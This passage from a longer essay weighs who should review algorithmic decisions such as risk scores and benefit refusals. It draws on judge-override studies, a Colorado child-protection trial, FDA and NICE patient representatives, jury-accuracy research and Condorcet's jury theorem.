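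Overseers can fail by overriding recommendations as well as by trusting them too much. Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Overseers may also intervene in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which is about college admissions, cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to correct the least accurate recommendations.

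Checking a system is also hard. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that it would have been the same without the score, but there is no reason to use scores if they may never change a sentence.

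This critique also weakens the claim that professionals are accountable, because the wrong professional may take the blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would hold him and the vendors responsible for choosing it.

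None of this makes lay people better overseers. Green presents evidence that they, too, tend to override algorithms in harmful ways, and objects to after-the-fact review in general because it leaves the injured person to ask for help. More encouragingly, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and people use algorithmic advice better if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing it.

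Later research on judges gives less reason to worry about blind trust. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed mostly American studies of risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole and found no sign of over-reliance. Judges often override the scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence on sentencing shrank over time. Overall, the scores have had at most a modest effect on decisions.

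The first randomised field trial in a court fits this pattern, although its 1,891 cases all came before a single judge. The judge saw a risk tool's recommendations in a random subset of cases and followed them about 70% of the time. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) found that the recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. The tool alone would have done worse, because it called for cash bail unnecessarily often. However, in a simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following a different algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, partly because judges released defendants with a 75% risk almost as readily as those with a 48% risk.

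Averages hide large differences between judges. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, some did better than the algorithm when they departed from it. These judges were much less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges jailed more people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address predicts little about misconduct. Professional review has an advantage here, because a court that keeps records could learn who its good reviewers are and give them more of the difficult cases. A lottery rules out choosing reviewers for their skill, as well as choosing them for bad reasons.

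Green and the later review differ about how common over-reliance is, but neither found good evidence that professionals reliably know when the machine is wrong. Both draw mainly on studies of people who see a recommendation while deciding a case. People who review a finished decision while an advocate points out its faults might do better.

### The child-protection experiment

The best evidence for trained staff comes from a county in Colorado, where social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial there that covered 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020. Teams of about five workers met on weekday mornings, heard each report and had to decide unanimously whether to send an investigator.

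For a random set of households, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. The score reflected the family's past contact with the agency but not the new allegation. The teams didn't have to consult it, but they did in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

Access to the score reduced later hospital admissions for injury by 21%, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13. This result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The teams chose different children to investigate, but did not investigate more families overall or more children with high scores. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases. Notes from the meetings suggest that workers who could see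 the score paid more attention to who had custody and to what had changed in the family.

Racial gaps in investigation narrowed too. Without the score, teams investigated Black children of below-median risk at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children of similar risk. With it, the rates were comparable. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is uncertain.

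The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law did not allow it. Grimon and Mills simulated one by assuming the agency would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. Gaps in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, sex and income were wider in the simulation than when teams used the score, though several of these estimates are imprecise. Teams with the score also did better at preventing harm than the simulated algorithm, but that difference could be due to chance. The comparison puts the algorithm at some disadvantage, because its designers meant it to inform workers' choices of which families to investigate, not to make those choices.

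Why the workers succeeded matters more for designing a review body than the size of the effect. They probably succeeded because they had heard the allegation, which was not available to the algorithm, and knew exactly what its score covered. Reviewers of a benefits system that processes the entire file have no such advantage unless someone brings them evidence the system missed, such as the consultant's letter. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the workers' training contributed. Team discussion may also have helped, since some gaps narrowed more in larger teams, but the agency did not assign team sizes at random.

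### Testing the system or reviewing the case

Green would shift most of the effort to before an agency starts using an algorithm. The agency would first have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision, that it works, and that the people overseeing it can do their job. Researchers would test the oversight in a laboratory, first with lay people because that is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it. The agency would then keep monitoring how staff use the system.

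Regulators could settle for a weak test of human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a reviewer has the power to overrule the system, but to learn whether she notices mistakes, a tester would have to give her files with known errors and count how many she finds.

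Whole-system testing can detect patterns that can't be seen in any single file. Suppose that 4% of refusals are wrong in one group of claimants and 6% in another. A panel that reviewed 600 random refusals, half from each group, would find about 12 wrong refusals in the first group and 18 in the second. A gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the system treated both groups equally. An audit of 5,000 refusals from each group would find about 200 and 300 wrong refusals, a gap that would almost never arise by chance.

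Such testing can overlook the individual. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that supervising a system through its aggregate performance works at scale but "sees individual harm late".

| Fault | Testing the whole system | Reviewing the single case |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive letter is missing from the system's data | Misses it if the testers use the same data | Can catch it if the claimant or her advocate produces the letter |
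| The system skips every scanned document | Catches it if the test files include scans | Reveals one instance, and the pattern only if someone compares cases |
| One group suffers more wrong refusals | Catches it with a large enough sample | Seldom |
| Risk estimates are too high overall | Catches it where later outcomes are known | No |
| People with good claims never appeal | Can include them in the sample | Misses them if it hears only appeals |
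| A claimant's situation is one that the test designers never imagined | Probably misses it | Can catch it at the hearing |

Testing also requires correct answers to compare with the AI's outputs. For a risk score, auditors can wait and see who reoffends, though, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. For a refused benefit, no later event shows whether the refusal was right, so somebody has to examine the sampled files by hand and decide. Trained assessors could get through thousands of them, but if they worked for the agency, the agency would be checking its own decisions. An independent tribunal or a lay panel could decide a random share of the same files without seeing the assessors' answers, and frequent disagreement would be a reason to distrust those answers.

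## The case for people affected by the decisions, and the record of patient panels

A third view is that people who live with AI decisions should review them, because they notice harms that a random sample may miss. For example, few caseworkers and few people drawn by lot have ever claimed a disability benefit. Someone who has claimed one knows that a person with a damaged spine has good weeks, and that a physiotherapist's note from such a week describes the claimant at her best.

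A random draw for 11 seats often leaves out small groups. If 5% of adults have claimed a disability benefit, about 57% of panels would include none of them, and balancing the draw by age, sex and education would hardly help.

Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital system, recruited 14 patients to a long-term panel that helps assess its AI tools, and trained them in the basics of AI. In monthly focus groups, they discuss simple explanations of a tool and questions about what patients value. Ethicists analyse the transcripts, add the views of clinicians and developers, and make recommendations to the hospital's leaders. The law professor Michelle Mello, who helped develop the program, reports in Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) that patients who know the hospital well can point out problems in the clinical routines around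 a tool, and that their involvement has not delayed assessments. *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (Mello, Nag and colleagues, 2026) calls patient involvement feasible and valuable. That judgement comes from people who ran the program or sat on the panel, after one year. The panel assesses tools and never rules on an individual patient's score.

### Decision subject representatives

Anna Lenhart's *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in June 2026, proposes giving people affected by AI decisions a formal role in the US government. Lenhart defines a decision subject as the person or party to whom a decision applies. Her argument starts from fairness metrics, the statistical tests of whether a system treats groups alike. A system cannot satisfy all of these tests at once, and many need sensitive data that privacy law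 may restrict. Someone therefore has to choose among them, and Lenhart wants decision subjects to take part in the choice.

Agencies would recruit the representatives through community groups rather than by lottery. For hiring software, they might look in job centres and libraries for workers whose job applications an AI system has screened. For education software, they might recruit students, parents and teachers, especially from poorer school districts. Training would cover how the agency works and how to avoid feeling intimidated by academics and industry experts.

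Most of the work would come before a system makes any decisions. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, would consult representatives while identifying a system's risks and testing it before awarding a contract, and again while monitoring its performance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would involve them in drafting standards for particular uses, such as hiring. Congress could also add similar programs to future AI laws.

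The representatives would only advise, by talking to staff or sitting on advisory committees. That puts them at L1 on the scale from Ovadya and colleagues, well below the hypothetical panel's L4. They could not reopen the warehouse worker's claim. But a representative who had once sent a scanned letter to the benefits agency might have asked, before the agency bought the system, whether it could read scans. An answer then would have helped every later claimant with a scanned letter.

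Lenhart warns of "participation washing", in which an agency consults people for show, and wants any pilot to measure whether representatives change final decisions. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, about AI in hospitals, argues that patients' role risks becoming "consultative rather than consequential" unless some part of the organisation has the job of receiving their views and acting on them.

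### One patient among fifteen

Lenhart's model is the Patient Representative Program of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which grew out of AIDS patients' demands for a say in drug development. The FDA asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs. By law, each committee includes a consumer representative, who speaks for the general public. Since 1991 the agency has also appointed patient representatives, who have the condition under discussion or care for someone who does.

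According to the FDA, its patient representatives need no scientific background. The agency pays them for meetings and sends them the papers two or three weeks ahead. They vote on drug committees but not on medical device panels. Some serve several times a year, and others are never asked to serve during their four-year term. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* points out that some committees have no patient representative.

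The committees have a lot of influence. Between 2010 and 2021 the FDA did what its committee recommended 262 times out of 298, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). The patient member's share of that influence is unknown. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers the same years, did not separate patients' and consumers' votes from experts' votes.

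The patient's vote probably seldom decides the outcome. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports a median of 15 members per meeting, and only three of the 88 meetings it covers ended in a tie. A patient could still change the discussion, and through it other people's votes, but the best evidence on this is discouraging. *Assessing Perspectivalism in Patient Participation* (2018) analysed what members said at 163 drug committee meetings and concluded that the two programs did not adequately ensure that patients' experiences entered the deliberation or the resulting policy. It also supports the worry that attempts to include patients can marginalize them further.

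Patients who come only to testify get even less attention. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, counted the words spoken by voting members, all of them experts, at 49 meetings. Members spoke about 1% of those words in the question sessions of the public hearing. They spoke in these sessions at ten meetings and asked a patient questions at two.

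Part of the difficulty comes from the question the committee has to answer. *What Can We Learn from Patient Input at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings?* (Rand and Eisenkraft Klein, 2025) describes a tension between asking members to judge clinical evidence and letting patients tell them how a drug worked for them. One person's recovery is weak evidence that a drug works. In a disability claim, however, the panel has to decide how far a condition limits one person's day, and a former claimant's experience is relevant to that question.

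Having no vote seems to make matters worse. In interviews for *Analysing the landscape for prescription to non-prescription reclassification (switch) in Germany*, a non-voting member of a German medicines committee reported feeling "not a real member", and some non-voting members missed most of the meetings. Committee members said they wanted to hear from patients or consumers, but thought the scientific discussions were too hard for them. A patient who got a seat would face colleagues with that opinion. Lay judges in mixed courts often defer to the professionals beside them even when those professionals don't think the discussions are too hard for lay people.

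### Advocates and their funders

A patient who sits on committees for years may become a professional advocate. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) reports figures consistent with that worry from 234 FDA drug meetings between 2013 and 2022. Only 39 consumer representatives covered 224 of these meetings, about six each, while the 98 patient representatives attended between two and three each. About 30% of the patient representatives and 36% of the consumer representatives were founders, directors or board members of an advocacy organisation.

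These figures do not show that service changed anybody, since many may have led such groups before the FDA chose them. The job description also favours advocates. In the Association of Health Care Journalists' *FDA Advisory Boards vote on approving new drugs*, Suzanne Robotti, a consumer representative since 2017, describes the role as one for a generalist who can evaluate clinical trials. The representative is also supposed to have relationships with advocacy groups.

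Experience does not necessarily make reviewers more lenient, either. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues found that, among the experts on device panels, the odds of voting against approval rose by about 10% with each additional meeting a member had attended. Whether patients change in the same way is an open question.

Drug company funding is the better-documented problem. At 38% of the meetings that Kanter and Mankowitz studied, a patient or consumer representative was active in an organisation that took money from drug companies that year. At 11%, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. Ties were especially common on the nervous system drugs committee, where a consumer representative had one at 89% of meetings. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted a group as unfunded whenever they could not identify its donors.

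*Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* cites a systematic review that found four studies of patient groups' positions on controversial issues. In those studies, industry-funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests. This does not prove that the funding changed any group's position, because companies prefer to fund groups that already agree with them. The difference hardly matters to a claimant or a patient, since the company's allies are heard more either way.

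The same pattern appears among members of the public who speak at FDA hearings. According to Mass General Brigham's *Positive experiences, conflicts of interest dominate FDA drug advisory meetings*, 82% of 1,481 testimonies supported approval and 43% disclosed a conflict of interest, usually funding from a drug company. Speakers with a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug. Disclosure is voluntary, and some large ties go undisclosed. *A review of public comments* reports that in 2020 the Alzheimer's Association wrote to the FDA in support of the drug aducanumab without mentioning at least $1.4 million it had received from the drug's makers since fiscal year 2018. The association denied that the money had unduly influenced it. The denial is not absurd, since the association reported revenue of over $432 million in 2023, but the letter did not give readers the information to judge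 for themselves.

The FDA deals with conflicts of interest mainly through a disclosure form, but its rules let it admit a conflicted member anyway. It may do so when its need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. That exception is reasonable for the only specialist in a rare disease. It would be hard to justify for a benefits panel, since an agency that refuses 100,000 people a year has many former claimants to ask.

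The form works badly for patients because the FDA designed it for scientists. Kanter and Mankowitz note that ties to a funded charity belong in the "Other Involvements" section, which takes up about 2% of the form. Draft guidance from 2016 classes such a tie as a problem of appearance, for which the FDA can grant a waiver. The FDA grants such waivers at 27% of meetings and has never published one. Kanter and Mankowitz recommend finishing the guidance, rewriting the form and publishing the waivers.

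Lenhart's proposal would have the same weakness. Under her model law, agencies would look for representatives with little or no financial interest in companies that provide AI decision systems. The FDA's patient and consumer representatives already rarely have such interests personally, and their financial ties are mostly through their organisations. Representatives could meet her criterion even if an AI vendor funded the job-training charity that nominated them.

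### NICE's two kinds of lay people

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, used to consult the general public and affected people separately. Its Citizens Council, now defunct, represented the general public. A minister told Parliament that an outside company advertised for volunteers, then chose members through a combination of random selection and telephone interviews, balancing the group by age, background and region (Hansard, 2002).

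The Council considered social values, such as what fairness requires when money is short, and did not vote on particular treatments. iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016) explains that NICE's board assessed each report and decided how to use it. The findings were meant to inform the principles that NICE's committees apply, so the Council affected any one patient's treatment only indirectly. It resembled a citizens' assembly more than a review panel. NICE has since asked the public for its views in other ways, including the dialogue reported in NICE's *Prioritisation Dialogue* (2024).

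Affected people sit on the committees that write NICE's clinical guidelines. NICE's *Decision-making committees* describes these lay members as people who use services, their families and carers, and members of the public or of community groups with relevant experience. They cannot be practitioners in the topic. NICE also expects them to reflect the experiences of many kinds of patient, not only their own. This rule is sensible, but it means members have to speak for patients they may never have met, which gives people who run patient groups an advantage.

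NICE has asked its lay members about their experience of the work, but it still has no settled measure of their influence. NICE's *Involving patients and carers in developing clinical guidelines* (2008) found that 89% of lay members rated the chair's support excellent or very good. *Community membership of NICE groups producing public health guidance* (Ursu and Cowl, 2010) surveyed members of NICE's public health groups about their training, support and contributions. Members can be satisfied with a committee that ignores them, so satisfaction is weak evidence of influence. NICE's progress report (2025) lists a project, still under way that December, to "better understand, describe, and measure impact".

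### Lay members of research ethics committees

Research ethics committees are closer to a standing review panel, because they are permanent and rule on one application after another. In the UK's National Health Service, a committee has up to 18 volunteers, a third of them lay, according to *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*. Lay members are defined as people who are not registered health professionals and whose main professional interest is not in research. They need not have taken part in a study themselves, so they may not be among the affected people they stand in for.

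Lay members take part in the decision as equals. Committees usually decide by discussion and occasionally vote. In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, one member said that some colleagues read the information sheet for participants "as if they were a participant" before reading the scientific protocol. A benefits panel could easily do something similar by reading the refusal letter before the agency's file. Members also called the chair quite influential, which is a concern for any panel with a permanent chair.

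Six lay people among 18 are harder to ignore than one patient among 15. According to *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*, the World Health Organization's guidance calls for enough lay members to influence decisions. The paper examined a committee with no lay members and argues that such a committee is less able to resist institutional bias and protect vulnerable groups. That is plausible, but the paper did not compare the committee with a similar one that had lay members.

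No study appears to have isolated what lay members add to research ethics committees, so supporters of lay membership still rely mainly on argument after decades of practice and thousands of decisions. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, complained that countries were spending heavily on these committees without checking whether they made research participants safer. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* later found that 53% of the studies it covered assessed committees' structures and protocols, while 25% looked at the outcome of the review.

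### Former claimants and random citizens in the disability case

Nobody has tested how former claimants would judge the warehouse worker's appeal, so any comparison with people drawn by lot is conjecture. Former claimants would probably ask at once when the physiotherapist wrote the note. Because the agency has lost documents of their own, they might also ask what else the worker had sent in, and so find the consultant's letter even if her advocate had missed it. Someone drawn by lot might accept the defender's point that the newest document is the best guide.

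Experience can mislead too. A member whose own back recovered in six months may doubt a claimant whose back did not. People who have fought the agency may also be tired of hearing arguments about whether it treats all claimants alike, so random citizens might look harder at that question.

The conflicts of interest differ as well. Someone with an open claim has a stake in how generously the panel reads the rules, and may fear annoying the agency. Someone whose claim failed may hold a grudge, while someone who succeeded after a long struggle may expect others to struggle too. Buyers and sellers serving as jurors on shopping sites have shown some bias towards their own side. A citizen drawn by lot has a taxpayer's interest in lower spending, which is tiny in any one case, and whatever prejudices about benefit claimants are common at the time.

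The way a panel recruits affects which people get a seat. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* warns that recruiting through advocacy groups tends to produce patients who understand health information, are comfortable with technology and already have good access to care. *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement* adds that the people most in need, such as the very ill, are often the least able to take part. Charities are unlikely to nominate a claimant who was too exhausted to appeal, even though the panel most needs to hear from people like her.

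A lottery among former claimants would avoid some of these problems. The panel's office could draw names from the agency's record of everyone it has refused, exclude anyone with an open claim and invite the rest to serve for a week. No charity or vendor would choose the members, and they would leave before they became professional panel members. Illness would still keep many away, so the office would have to offer shorter days and remote hearings.

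### Mixing the two

Former claimants could also share a panel with members drawn from the whole population. The FDA's committees already have patient seats and separate consumer seats for the public, but the Patient, Consumer, and Public Health Coalition (2023) complained that patients, health professionals and people with industry ties were occupying the consumer seats. One consumer representative was the lead medical writer at a company that serves drug firms. A mixed panel would need strict rules about who can hold each kind of seat, and someone outside the agency to apply them.

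The number of seats reserved for former claimants can have a large effect on a panel's decisions. Suppose a panel has 11 members and needs six votes to set aside a refusal. Each member drawn by lot has a 30% chance of voting for the claimant in a weak case and a 60% chance in a strong one, and former claimants always vote for her. If members vote independently, her chances of winning are as follows.

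| Make-up of the panel | Weak case | Strong case |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 drawn from the population | 8% | 75% |
| One former claimant | 15% | 83% |
| Three former claimants | 45% | 95% |
| Three former claimants, and the claimant must also win a majority of the other eight | 6% | 59% |

Real former claimants would not vote as a bloc, and members who confer do not vote independently, so their effect would be smaller than the table shows. Still, three reliably sympathetic votes could turn a panel that rejects most weak claims into one that accepts nearly half of them. Requiring a double majority prevents this, but it also makes strong claims fail more often than they would with a panel that had no former claimants.

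Reserving a single seat for a former claimant distorts the verdict least and would still give the panel someone who knows to ask about the good week. The same arrangement has served patients poorly at the FDA. But on a lay panel, the former claimant would sit with a bus driver and a shop manager instead of 14 specialists, and might well know more about the benefit than anyone else there.

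## Can randomly chosen people judge technical cases? The evidence from juries

Most members of a lay panel, like the bus driver and the shop manager, would know little about disability benefits and less about software. Criminal juries offer the best evidence on whether such people can follow a difficult case. *Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost two-thirds of countries rely on lay people to some extent in criminal cases. Some countries have restricted or abolished the practice because of doubts about lay competence and bias.

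### Judges and juries at the same trials

Researchers can seldom check a verdict against the truth, so they have compared juries with the judges who sat through the same trials. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided 3,576 cases that were before juries. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of that work with serious criminal trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Judges wrote down their verdict before the jury returned. Jurors and lawyers also filled in questionnaires, whereas Kalven and Zeisel had only the judges' opinion of what the jurors were thinking.

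| Outcome | 1950s trials | 2000–01 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both would convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both would acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judges and juries agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones, a difference small enough to be chance. (Both figures count hung juries, which could not reach a verdict, as half convictions and half acquittals.) In the later trials, agreement was close to 90% in Los Angeles and Phoenix but about 65% in the Bronx and Washington. Prosecutors in different cities may send different kinds of case to trial, so this gap does not show that some cities have better jurors.

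Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that juries disagree with judges more in complicated trials, as they should if they often failed to follow the case. Judges and juries agreed in 76% of trials where the judge rated the evidence as simple and 81% where the judge rated it as moderately complex. They agreed in 78% of trials with simple legal questions and 72% of trials with very complex ones. Both differences could be due to chance.

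This is weaker support for lay review of AI decisions than it first appears, because few of the trials were complex. Judges rated the evidence as highly complex in only 13 trials, and agreed with the jury in seven of them. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 25% to 81%. Jurors rated 16 trials as highly complex, and judge and jury agreed in 13 of those. A felony trial may also be complex because it has many witnesses, which is a different difficulty from understanding how software produced a score.

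When judge and jury disagreed, the jury had usually acquitted someone whom the judge would have convicted. This was clearest in cases where the judge thought the evidence was of medium strength. In those cases, juries acquitted 35 defendants whom judges would have convicted, and convicted only 10 whom judges would have acquitted. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that juries understand the evidence much as judges do but require more of it to convict. The pattern reversed in the few cases that judges considered weak, and it did not appear in Phoenix.

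Lay reviewers of AI decisions might likewise want more proof from an agency than its officials would. They would then set aside more refusals, and the agency might blame their ignorance when the disagreement was about how much proof is enough. But American jurors know that a conviction can send someone to prison, and nobody has shown that lay people would demand as much proof for a benefit refusal.

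### Why agreement is not accuracy

A judge and a jury can agree because both are right, because the same lying witness fooled both, or by chance. In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, Spencer (2006) calculates that, given how often each convicts, they would agree in 62% of cases even if their verdicts were unrelated. They actually agreed in 80% of the 1950s trials and 77% of the later ones, not counting hung juries.

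Spencer's method turns agreement into an estimate of accuracy without treating the judge as correct. In the simplest version, the judge and the jury are each right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

which gives

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

An agreement rate of 77% between judge and jury implies that juries were right about 87% of the time, and 80% implies 89%. The equation has a second solution, in which judge and jury are both usually wrong, because they would then agree just as often. Spencer uses the higher solution, but the agreement rate alone cannot justify that choice.

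Even that figure is probably too high. If judges are more accurate than juries, the juries made more than half of the mistakes. If judges were 10 percentage points more accurate, juries in the later trials would be right about 82% of the time. Shared mistakes also inflate the estimate, because they count as agreement even though both judge and jury are wrong. The 87% and 89% are therefore best read as upper limits, and only for the trials in these two collections, which were not random samples.

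Spencer also used the ratings of the evidence to estimate each kind of mistake separately. In one version of the model, the juries in the later trials were right 83% of the time and the judges would have been right 88% of the time. About 28 of every 100 defendants were innocent. Juries convicted about seven of those 28 and acquitted about 10 of the 72 who were guilty. Judges would have convicted about 10 of the innocent and acquitted only one or two of the guilty. So juries seem to have made more mistakes overall but fewer wrongful convictions, the worst kind of mistake, although the sample is too small to be sure of either difference. The model also leaves out evidence that is strong but misleading. That is a serious omission here, because a computer score can be plausible but wrong.

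A five-point gap would be tolerable in a lay panel if professional reviewers were at real risk of capture. In the earlier illustration, a one-in-six chance of capture was enough to offset the gap.

Spencer points out that a "correct" verdict can mean one that matches what really happened or one that is the right response to the evidence presented. Suppose the warehouse worker's true score is 10 points, so she does not qualify for the benefit. The panel was still right to send her case back, because the consultant's letter had not been read and so the agency had not shown that its refusal was correct. Anyone measuring a panel's accuracy has to choose between these meanings first.

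The office running a standing panel could use the same method, sending a random sample of files to two panels without telling either the other's verdict. If they agreed on 80% of the files, each would be right at most about 89% of the time, assuming panels are right more often than wrong. The office would also learn which kinds of case panels tend to disagree on. In a subset of the 1950s trials that Spencer cites, judges and juries agreed in 91% of the cases that the judge called clear and 59% of those the judge called close. A refusal that ignores a decisive document is likely to be a clear case, while a dispute over whether pain is worth nine points or twelve is likely to be close.

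### What helps and harms a lay group's reasoning

Trial procedures help jurors. Lawyers present both sides, a judge keeps out improper evidence, and jurors must talk to each other before they decide. Hans and colleagues argue that discussion can improve fact-finding because jurors test one another's readings of the evidence. How jurors organise the discussion also matters.

In verdict-driven deliberation, members vote at the start and then argue for the sides they have taken. In evidence-driven deliberation, they go through the evidence together, try to agree on what happened, and vote late. A verdict-driven panel might divide at once over whether computers can be trusted with disability claims, and members who have announced a verdict may be reluctant to change it. An evidence-driven panel would begin by listing the documents, and would soon find one that nobody had assessed. However, evidence-driven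 deliberation takes longer, which is a drawback for a panel hearing three cases a day.

Jurors can misapply legal instructions even when they are trying to follow them. Eisenberg and colleagues cite a 1971 survey in which Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked judges and jurors to express two standards of proof as percentages. For "beyond a reasonable doubt", the criminal standard, judges answered 89% on average and jurors 79%. For the ordinary civil standard, that a claim is more likely true than not, judges answered 61% and jurors 77%. The jurors treated the two standards as nearly the same. Only 25 jurors took part, and in real trials juries want more proof than judges do, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Even so, if the law says that an agency must show its refusal was probably correct, some panel members may require near-certainty without saying so. Clerks could reduce that risk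 by working through two or three sample cases with the members on Monday.

Panels can also misinterpret an AI system's error rates. Suppose a fraud detector flags 90% of dishonest claimants and 5% of honest ones, and 1% of claimants are dishonest. Among 10,000 claimants, the system flags 90 of the 100 who are dishonest and 495 of the 9,900 who are honest, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged claimants are dishonest. But if an official tells the panel that the system wrongly flags only one honest person in 20, members may conclude that a flagged claimant is 95% likely to be dishonest. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

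Mock jurors have made this mistake in experiments, and trained professionals make it too. It is much easier to see when the figures are given as numbers of people, as in the last paragraph, than as percentages. A panel's office could require every deployer to present its error rates as numbers of people, including how many people in the claimant's position the system judges wrongly.

Members also need to be able to ask questions, because both advocates may overlook the same point. If a shop manager on the panel asks whether the system can read a scanned letter, the answer could decide the case. The risk is that members will treat an unanswered question as evidence against the side that failed to answer it. The burden of proof should determine when they may do so.

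### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for eleven members instead of one dates from 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. The theorem applies when a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter is more likely than not to choose correctly and does so independently of the others. Under these conditions, as *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) states, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

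Suppose each of 11 members is independently right 60% of the time. The majority is right when at least six members are. There are 462 ways to choose six people from 11, so the probability that exactly six are right is 462 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵, or about 22%. Adding the probabilities for seven through 11 brings the total to about 75%, so the majority is right more often than any single member.

The proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) shows why adding members can make a panel more accurate. When a panel grows from nine members to 11, the two newcomers matter only if the first nine split five to four. If each member is right 60% of the time, the newcomers correct a wrong majority in 6% of cases and overturn a right one in 4%, so the panel's accuracy rises by two percentage points. Adding people helps only if they understand the question well enough to be right more than half the time. Below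 50%, adding members makes the panel less accurate, and 11 members who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 25% of the time.

That 75% is an average over all votes, and a narrow vote deserves much less confidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for this. If each voter is right with probability *p*, a majority that wins by *d* votes is right with probability

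1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*).

A six-to-five vote on the 60% panel is therefore right only 60% of the time, no more often than one member deciding alone.

The formula treats votes for either side alike, but most appeals may come from people whom the agency refused correctly. In the invented agency described earlier, 24% of appeals concerned real mistakes. The next table combines that figure with the same panel members, who are each right 60% of the time.

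| Vote against the refusal | Chance the refusal was wrong, if half of appeals are justified | The same, if 24% are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | 60% | 32% |
| 7 to 4 | 77% | 52% |
| 8 to 3 | 88% | 71% |
| 9 to 2 | 94% | 84% |

With members this inaccurate, a panel that set aside a refusal by six votes to five would usually be wrong to do so. Requiring eight votes would prevent this but leave more wrong refusals in place. Every figure would be higher with more accurate members, so designers need some measure of accuracy before they can choose a voting rule sensibly.

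### When members make the same mistake

The theorem's least realistic assumption is that votes are independent. Panel members read the same file, hear the same two advocates and live in the same society. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors' votes share a common cause, the evidence they all see, and that this is arguably true of every courtroom case. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors cannot correct the error.

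Suppose members are still right 60% of the time on average, but their accuracy varies by case. In three-quarters of cases the file is sound, and each member is right 70% of the time. In the other quarter the file contains something misleading, such as a confident but false reason generated by the AI system, and each member is right only 30% of the time. The majority of an 11-member panel is then right in 92% of the sound cases and 8% of the misleading ones. That is 71% overall, compared with 75% if members were 60% accurate in every case.

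The loss is small with 11 members but grows as more are added. A panel of 101 independent members would be right about 98% of the time, but a panel with shared mistakes could never do better than 75% at any size, because a large panel gets nearly every misleading case wrong. For the claimant with a misleading file, even 11 members are worse than a single member, who would have given her a 30% chance of a correct verdict.

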